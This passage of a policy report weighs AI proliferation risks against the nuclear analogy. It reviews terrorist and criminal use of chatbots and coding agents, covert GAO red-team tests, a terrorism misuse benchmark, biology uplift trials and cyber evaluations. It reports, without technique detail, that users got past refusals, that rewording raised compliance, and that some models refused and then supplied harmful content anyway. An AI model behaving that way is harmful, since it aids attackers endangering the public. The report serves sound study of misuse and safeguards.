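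| Change in cost | Slow | Falling as biotechnology improves | Already cheap | Fell to almost nothing | Rising at the frontier, falling for any set ability |
| Value to defenders | Little against terrorists | High for developing vaccines and tests | High for police and armies | Very high | High for securing software, less certain elsewhere |

AI is hard to classify because chips and weights have nearly opposite properties. Chips are somewhat like uranium because few companies can make the most advanced ones, each has to be manufactured, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to spot large undeclared data centres easily. They also think chips have one advantage over uranium, because designers can build tracking into them.

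Model weights are much more like encryption software than uranium. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how copies spread quickly after a release, with thousands of altered versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that have had their safeguards removed. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the same problem in biology, where others can use a "cookbook" for a weapon indefinitely once someone publishes it. Their uranium comparison doesn't fit this problem of copying and reuse.

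Pathogens are probably the closest match overall. They are cheap to copy and hard to detect, and legitimate researchers need them. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton worried that one person could use AI to design something like Covid. The match is imperfect because growing a pathogen takes skill and a stolen sample can die, whereas a copied model works exactly as well as the original.

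The last test, value to defenders, is the most contested. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented a group of OpenAI whistleblowers, rejects the argument that openness will make AI safer as it made other software safer. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he says that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. He was talking about future models, and thought the models available at the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk.

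Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer a counterexample in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Programs called fuzzers find flaws in software by bombarding it with unusual inputs, at a scale no human could match. They have been free to download for years, and attackers can use them as easily as anyone, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. This answers Lessig's argument for the case of well-maintained software. It is less reassuring about pathogens and rarely updated systems, where attackers keep the advantages that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

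### The bomb that needs less and less uranium

Toner argues that the nuclear comparison fails on cost. She imagines a world in which scientists keep finding ways to build a small bomb from less uranium, at a lower level of enrichment. At first, governments would only need to monitor large uranium stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

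Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235 today and the requirement halves every year:

| Years from now | Uranium-235 needed |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 25 kg |
| 5 | 780 g |
| 10 | 24 g |
| 13 | 3 g |

A garden ten metres square, dug a metre deep, yields about 150 tonnes of soil, which at a typical concentration contains roughly 3 grams of uranium-235. If the amount needed for a weapon halved every year, it would fall to that level after thirteen years, and inspectors would have to treat gardens as a possible source. If it halved once a decade, this would take 130 years.

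The conclusion therefore depends on how fast hardware requirements fall. Toner thinks they fall quickly in AI, where a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. If she is right, a system of inspections built around today's data centres would soon cover the wrong sites.

Her analogy overlooks a difference between uranium and AI models. Uranium is in the soil whatever governments do, but a cheap and dangerous model exists only if somebody trains it, and it spreads only if somebody releases or leaks it. Developers make cheaper models partly by using published research behind expensive ones or by training on their outputs. Secrecy at the frontier might therefore slow the fall in cost, although a single capable developer could undermine it by releasing a model.

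Toner also considers the objection that the danger doesn't stay fixed. If defenders always have better models, they may be able to block hacks designed by older models or develop vaccines against viruses that older models helped engineer. She accepts that this could work in some cases. It seems more likely to work for software than for biology.

### The encryption precedent

Opponents of restriction can point to encryption as a rival precedent. For much of the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that criminals would use it to communicate beyond the reach of the police. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the government also proposed "backdoors" that would let it read private messages, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer under the Arms Export Control Act. The programmer, Phil Zimmermann,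 had written PGP, a free encryption program that spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

Protesters wore T-shirts printed with encryption code, which made it fairly obvious that the export rules were absurd. The rules also weakened legitimate products. American companies often had to sell foreign customers software with 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days using borrowed computers. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted weak keys from that period, which left their visitors open to attack.

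Encryption went on to secure online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments shouldn't automatically respond to a new technology with extraordinary restrictions, especially ones that fall on toolmakers and the public instead of the people who cause harm. They acknowledge that the history is mixed, noting that terrorist bombings after the invention of dynamite led Americans to accept more government surveillance.

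They also ask supporters of nonproliferation where the restrictions would end, and whether governments would block open-weight releases, approve every new model or stop researchers from moving abroad. The question is fair, because enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though governments had a physical material to track. A similar system for software might need new powers each time the technology changed.

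The history of encryption controls is good evidence that governments struggle to contain software and can harm defenders when they try. It is weaker evidence about a technology that might contribute to a pandemic. Encryption helps criminals hide, but it doesn't give them a new way to kill large numbers of people, so the worst outcome of leaving it alone was much milder. A competent programmer can also write encryption software from a published description, which nobody can do with a frontier model. Finally, a company can't make encryption strong for honest customers and weak for criminals, but the developer of a closed model has at least some chance of withholding help with pathogens while still helping with everything else.

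### Chips, delay and what is left of the comparison

Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. That is correct for model weights but goes too far for frontier training. Toner, who shares their scepticism, points out that training a frontier model can take hundreds of thousands of leading chips. She thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a world-class cluster.

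Chip controls affect terrorists less directly than uranium controls do. A group that wants a nuclear bomb has to get hold of the material, so guarding the material stops the group. But hardly any terrorist group could afford to train a frontier model even if chips were freely available, so chip controls mainly reduce the number of companies and governments that could train a dangerous model and then release or lose it. They protect against terrorists only if the remaining developers keep their weights closed and secure, which the controls do nothing to ensure.

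Delaying access has some value even if every dangerous ability eventually spreads. Suppose a new model would raise the number of successful attacks from 0.05 a year to 0.5. Keeping it from attackers for two years would prevent 0.9 attacks on average, even if all of them had it in the third year. If defenders used the time to halve the chance of success, the later rate would be 0.25 a year instead of 0.5. Toner supports modest delays for this reason. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but they expect it to gain a few months at most and would put the effort into preparation.

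The comparison holds best for the production of frontier models, which is expensive, concentrated and fairly visible. It also holds in that a release can't be undone, although a released model is more like a published weapon design than a stock of uranium. It fails for permanent containment, because nuclear inspectors can guard the same kinds of material for decades, while an AI regulator would have to stop a given ability from spreading as it became cheaper and easier to hide.

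The comparison may also hold politically. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms out of self-preservation, because none of them wanted such weapons in uncertain hands. Rival governments could have the same interest in keeping models that can design pathogens from terrorists. Agreement would probably be harder to reach, since governments would first have to decide which abilities were too dangerous to release, and their own companies may want to sell or give away models that have them.

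## What have terrorists and criminals done with AI so far?

Terrorists and criminals have mostly used the same AI services as everyone else. Former insurgents describe asking ordinary chatbots for military advice, and several lone attackers consulted one before they struck. Extortionists have gone further and used AI agents to do much of their data theft. An agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. None of the best-documented cases involved a non-state group using AI to make a pandemic pathogen or a nuclear weapon, the dangers behind the comparison with uranium.

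### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement based in northeastern Nigeria. The conflict around it has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Most of them died before chatbots existed. The movement's two main factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is part of the Islamic State's network, and a rival known as JAS.

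Antonia Juelich, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members and published the results in July 2026 as *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*. She conducted the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026 (*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026). Earlier research had mostly found jihadists using AI for propaganda, the use outsiders can see online.

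Her interviewees described much more organised use of AI. Both factions had set up specialist units behind the front line, as HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports. Unit members put questions to the AI tools, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed the accounts and paid subscriptions. Each unit had five to twenty people, according to ASIS International. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed their questions to a commander or a unit member, who sent back an answer.

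Outsiders taught the factions to do this. Foreign operatives visited ISWAP's camps between 2023 and 2025, bringing laptops and training selected commanders. One session reportedly drew 30 to 50 people. JAS's trainers came from other jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks the know-how spreads between armed groups through channels that already carried weapons and drone skills.

The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Former members said they had used these tools to plan operations, maintain captured weapons, work on explosives and review attacks. They said AI had made their bombs more powerful and helped smaller units carry out better-coordinated attacks. The tools refused some requests, but trained users found ways around the refusals.

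All of this relies on the recollections of 27 people who had left the movement, and people describing a new weapon may well overrate it. HSToday notes that Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities, or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a stronger claim from her report, that several AI-assisted improvements together enabled complex operations that no single improvement would have allowed, but even that doesn't establish that the group needed AI for those operations.

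Some of this help seems to have been available without AI. Insurgents understood the value of small units long before chatbots, Boko Haram was already building bombs, and the foreign trainers could presumably have taught tactics directly. But a chatbot can answer questions at any hour and on almost any subject, without an expert having to travel to a camp. The likely gain was speed and convenience, which can still get people killed in a war.

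Most of the use dates from 2024, so the models are old by now. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved that year. The paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were then among the most capable models in existence, and anyone with a bank card could subscribe. The companies say their safeguards have improved a lot since, and Juelich didn't test whether the same approaches would still work.

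### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for the US Congress, covertly tested the newer safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its staff tested each platform once, with a randomly assigned scenario of either a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November.

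In every test, the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

None of the information was new, but the GAO was impressed that the platforms assembled in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. That comparison is an estimate, because the tests didn't include a second team doing the same work with a search engine. The investigators were also professionals, and the GAO acknowledges that the time needed would vary with the topic and the user's experience. Carrying out an attack would also require much more than a plan.

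One run per platform is too few to show which is safest, and the GAO withheld which platform produced which plan. But the tests show that all four companies' safeguards could fail against a persistent user. This counts against the argument that access is the key variable, because these were closed services and the investigators still got what they wanted. The companies told the GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

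### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, compared a much wider range of models. It announced the first results in July in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). *Guardrails Under Test*, an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, explains the design.

The organisation listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed). Each test was a single question, with no follow-up and no retry after a refusal. To measure uplift, the testers searched the web for what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much the model's answer added.

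About a third of nearly 2,500 answers gave usable help beyond what the searches produced. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, so counting refusals alone would have overstated how safe they were. They refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of requests about some other weapons. Asking for the same technical content in different words raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

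Among models with their safeguards intact, closed ones weren't consistently safer than open ones. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight family from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, while two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom. Open-weight models stood out as more dangerous when someone had removed their trained refusals. Two models altered this way complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

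The sample included only four closed models, so it provides weak evidence about how open and closed models compare. The individual rankings are probably noisy too, because 2,500 answers spread over 27 models, 26 subjects and three wordings come to little more than one per combination. The graders also judged only the text. Testing whether a person could act on it would take a controlled trial with human participants.

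CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism had tested more than 130 models by October, and three in five had failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This is a sensible standard for a safeguard that has to work every time, but a model can fail it without usually helping terrorists.

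*Guardrails Under Test* uses the results to make an argument that competes with the one about access. A model's capability limits how much help it can give, but how readily it answers determines how much of that help an attacker gets. On this view, a highly capable model that reliably refuses is less dangerous than a mediocre one that answers everything. This seems right for conventional attacks, since many models already have enough knowledge to be useful. It is less convincing for a task that only the best models can do, because a weaker model couldn't help the attacker even if it answered.

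### Lone attackers

Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 public cases in which people used AI for practical help with terrorism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, though the use of AI may not have caused them. Investigators have probably become more likely to check a suspect's chatbot history, so an increase in recorded cases wouldn't necessarily mean that the threat had grown.

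On 1 January 2025 a US Army Special Forces soldier killed himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring several bystanders. Investigators found that he had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives, as IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* notes. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available online, along with warnings. With his training, he also had other ways to learn about explosives.

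In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program, which it didn't name. Prosecutors charged a second man with supplying him with large quantities of chemicals. If they were right, the bomber depended on another person for materials that a chatbot could not have supplied.

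Other attackers needed almost no technical knowledge. The German broadcaster DW reports that a 16-year-old wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. Authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, according to ABC News. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* discusses the case of a teenager arrested by Montreal police in August 2026, who had allegedly used AI in the possible planning of a school attack.

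A frontier model's scientific ability matters little in such cases. *Guardrails Under Test* suggests that a chatbot can instead be dangerous by encouraging someone, settling their doubts and refining their reasons over a long conversation. That's plausible, but a single case can't establish it, because nobody knows what the attacker would have done without the chatbot.

*AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research institute GovAI, describes two ways future AI could make bombings more likely. It could give plotters better technical help than they could otherwise get, or make them harder to detect, for instance by reducing their need to contact other people. The second may well matter more for a lone attacker, since police can learn of a plot when the plotter looks for help.

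A closed chatbot can also make detection easier, because the developer may be able to read the conversation. According to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, a shooter allegedly planned their attack with ChatGPT, and OpenAI didn't contact local police even though its safety team had recommended it. If the shooter had used an open-weight model on their own computer, no company could have seen the conversation.

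### Extortion and other crime

AI's contribution is easier to see in cybercrime, because a model can carry out the work instead of only giving advice. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* summarises the extortion, employment fraud and ransomware cases in Anthropic's August 2025 threat report. In the extortion case, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The models behind Claude Code were among the most capable available at the time. In another case, Anthropic judged that a man selling ransomware couldn't have built it without Claude, which is unusually direct evidence of uplift.

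Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes larger cases. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. At a software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In a third operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours.

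A single French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist exploited a previously undocumented software flaw and took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. Anthropic believes that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. It also reports that the methods of a suspected state-sponsored campaign from 2025 have since spread to criminals and lone individuals.

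A weapons cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. Safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. A test launch apparently failed, and the cell returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The cell's members already had expertise and hardware, and by the time Anthropic banned them, they had built a simulation toolkit that didn't need Claude. The ban could therefore slow the programme but not undo the progress they had already made.

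Nearly all the misuse in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse the company found of its stronger Fable and Mythos models was one case of illicit distillation. The stronger safeguards on those models may have worked, or most attackers may not have needed anything better. Part of the reason is also that Anthropic didn't launch Fable for general use until June 2026, more than halfway through the period the report covers.

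At least one criminal has sought a model before its release. This Russian-speaking extortionist attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic, all of which failed. The case is good evidence for two of the claims behind restricting access, that some criminals value the most advanced systems and that a developer can sometimes keep them out.

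Ordinary access was much easier to get. The French-speaking activist ran the whole campaign on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and ShinyHunters affiliates used stolen keys for some of their attacks. Checking who opens an account does little to stop someone using a legitimate customer's credentials.

Technical skill also distinguishes the most dangerous users less than it once did. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, roughly how well someone combines AI tools into a larger operation, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors.

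Developers' reports cover only the misuse that a company detected on its own service, and Anthropic selected notable cases rather than typical ones. A criminal who runs an open-weight model privately would probably not appear in any developer's report. The reports therefore show that some criminals use closed models and are detected, but not that criminals prefer closed models.

### Did they need the most capable models?

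The table roughly summarises the main cases. The last column is a judgement about what the users would probably have done otherwise, since no one has tested this.

| Case | AI used | Among the most capable of its day? | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boko Haram, mostly 2024 | Several commercial chatbots, some on paid plans | Some probably were; exact versions unclear | Foreign trainers, manuals, trial and error |
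| Las Vegas bombing, 2025 | ChatGPT | Exact version unclear | Web searches and military training |
| Palm Springs bombing, 2025 | Unnamed chat program | Unknown | Web searches |
| Data extortion, 2025 | Claude Code | Yes | More accomplices, or fewer victims |
| GAO tests, 2026 | Four public platforms | Exact versions withheld | Weeks or months of research |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Claude models below Fable and Mythos | Close to it | More people and more time |
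| Yemen weapons cell, 2026 | Claude models below Fable and Mythos | Close to it | Human software engineers |

Without AI, the terrorists could mostly have used cheap, familiar alternatives, while the hackers would have had to find skilled people. So capability seems to have mattered more in cybercrime, where agents had to complete long tasks, than in bombings, where the users mainly wanted information. But even the hackers used products that Anthropic sold to the public. A policy that restricted only the most capable model would have prevented few, if any, of these cases.

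Sceptics expect this pattern to last. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorist groups will rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open tools, and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of this reasoning but points out that an open-weight model without safeguards is also cheap and adaptable, and that no company can watch its users or cut them off. If terrorists prefer such models, guarding the newest closed models addresses the wrong problem.

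An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. People are already using AI for conventional attacks, which supports giving these attacks more attention but doesn't show that the companies worry too much about catastrophe.

Supporters of restriction can fairly reply that they are trying to prevent a rare event, and that a few years without one prove little. In the earlier illustration, attackers succeeded 0.05 times a year, and a better model raised the rate to 0.5. If attacks are independent, the chance of three years with no success is about 86% at the lower rate and 22% at the higher one. Three years without a successful attack would therefore be evidence against the higher rate, but not nearly enough to rule it out.

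### Predicting the first major attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock, Juelich and colleagues (2026) imagine that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack has already happened and work back to its causes. They examine how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack at different points in a model's life. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur and two hypothetical scenarios.

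Including distributors broadens the debate beyond the companies that train frontier models. A site that hosts altered open-weight models, or a firm that rents out the computers to run them, may be the last business able to intervene.

Falsifiable predictions are useful here because people on every side could claim a future attack as proof that they were right. An attack with an old open-weight model would count heavily against a policy aimed only at the newest systems. If the attackers used a stolen frontier model after failing with weaker ones, that would be strong evidence that access to the most capable systems had made the difference.

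## Do more capable models make biological and cyber attacks easier?

AI models have clearly become better at biology and hacking. Most of the evidence comes from test scores, which leave out much of what an attack involves. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, called a cheap, powerful model that runs on local hardware "the perfect assistant" for a non-state actor seeking a weapon of mass destruction. Researchers can partly measure how much such an assistant helps, and so far they have found large gains in answering biology questions, small and uncertain gains in the laboratory, and the clearest gains in hacking.

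### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. The control group works on a task with ordinary internet access, while the other group does the same task with the internet and an AI model. Both groups get the same amount of time, and ideally the judges don't know who had the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results, or the ratio of one to the other. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or motivated, and researchers could mistake that for an effect of the model.

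Small trials produce unreliable ratios. If one person in fifty succeeds without a model and two in fifty succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, but a single lucky participant could account for that. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data. If the interval for a ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean the model was useless.

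Researchers can't ethically ask people to make a weapon, so they use written plans, exam questions or harmless laboratory work as stand-ins. Someone then has to judge how much a good result would help a real attacker.

### From written plans to expert-level answers

In January 2024, the research institute RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, one of the first such studies. Small teams playing attackers spent several weeks planning a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups. RAND tested models from 2023, so its result is now mainly of historical interest.

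OpenAI reported a similar experiment the same month on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With access to GPT-4, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' answers scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. If the gap was real, the model helped trained people more than novices.

Models looked much more formidable on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and its partners released in April 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories that a scientist would normally take to an experienced colleague. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. o3 beat 94% of the experts (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology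 Tasks*).

However, the test measures how well a model answers questions written by experts. A novice who gets stuck may not know which details to mention, or may not notice a wrong answer. Developers therefore began running trials with people. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with the model scored 63%. According to Zhang and colleagues, this evidence contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards, though earlier trials of this kind often had only eight to ten participants.

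Developers have since found it harder to show that a model is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Zhang's paper on profiling attackers. A state programme already employs scientists, so this admission has little bearing on novices. It is more relevant to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which also had scientists.

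### The same models on a screen and in a laboratory

Two larger studies that appeared in February 2026 tested novices with leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked only at a computer in one study and in a laboratory in the other.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets for which expert scores were available. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

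An effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison with experts favours the novices, who had ample time while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Ten people with backgrounds outside science and engineering completed most of the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 mostly did one coding task each. The models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the participants probably got less out of the models than a practised user would.

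The laboratory trial had a much less dramatic result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks they worked alone in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, with safety training but no scientific instruction. They attempted five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The 77 participants who had AI used it with the developers' safety filters switched off.

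Four of those 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few did, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling in the odds of success.

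The partial results are more informative. When asked to keep cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they chose after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

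In the earlier illustration, making attacks ten times as likely to succeed raised the number of successful attacks from 0.05 a year to 0.5. A factor of 1.4 would raise it to 0.07, and a factor of 2.62 would raise it to 0.13. Success at a laboratory task isn't the same as success at an attack, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a tenfold gain is far too high an estimate for novices using mid-2025 models.

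Since the two studies used many of the same models, differences in the models can't explain much of the gap between 4.16 and 1.4. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation, because participants could copy a correct answer from the screen but had to carry out even correct instructions by hand, often over several days. The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. In the DNA-assembly task, they often recommended the wrong materials, and participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right materials.

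Supporters of restriction have good reason not to be too reassured by this. The models in the trial are far weaker than those of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors in the kind of analysis their participants failed at. But the trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, because participants had a working laboratory, could order from a stocked inventory and didn't have to hide what they were doing.

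### Tacit knowledge and the failure of Aum Shinrikyo

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. In a laboratory, it includes keeping a steady hand, working cleanly and noticing when cells look slightly wrong. If making biological weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a model that supplies perfect written instructions removes only part of the difficulty.

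Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, is the standard example. It had thousands of members, tens of millions of dollars and several trained scientists, including a biologist who had studied virology at a leading university. It tried for years to use botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1993 members sprayed what they believed to be anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Later analysis showed that the bacteria were a veterinary vaccine strain, which doesn't cause the disease in people.

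Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former senior members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 report published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. They concluded that the sect lacked the tacit knowledge to make biological weapons, but they also described poor management, a leader whose whims redirected the work, and repeated accidents. Aum did better with chemical weapons, where it had a capable chemist, although the nerve agent it released on the Tokyo subway was impure and was spread by a crude method.

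Aum's failure doesn't show that hands-on skill was the only obstacle. The sect also used a harmless strain, which was a problem of materials and ordinary factual knowledge. A knowledgeable adviser might have warned the sect about the strain, and a present-day model might do the same if it didn't refuse. A model would have had more trouble fixing the sect's management or giving its members years of practice.

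The laboratory trial suggests that tacit knowledge is a much greater barrier for some tasks than for others. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the control group managed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a movement that text only describes. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. If a good video can teach some of this tacit knowledge, models that watch a person work and correct them may eventually lower the barrier further.

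### What evaluators found about Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking is done on a computer rather than in a laboratory, so a model can do much of the work directly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because it judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on isolated puzzles and simulated attacks. In the puzzles, a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The main simulation was a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts,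 and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones because no staff were trying to stop the attack and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. Many real organisations fit that description, however, and the model was still improving with more inference compute when it reached the test's limit.

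Mythos Preview failed a second AISI simulation, involving industrial control systems, in that first evaluation. A later version finished it in three of ten attempts, becoming the first model to complete both simulations. AISI also shortened its estimate of how long AI's hacking ability takes to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed better than even the newer estimate predicted.

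Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding flaws in software from exploiting them, which means working out how to use a known flaw to crash a program or take control of it. An attacker who wants to use a new flaw needs both abilities.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index of exploitation capability and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A seven-month lead is large in such a fast-moving field, but on the earlier trend, models would still have reached Mythos Preview's level by about November 2026.

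The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 average. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as an elite human researcher. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. There is some evidence that smaller models could have recognised several of them. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI suspects that the model's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which saves human time.

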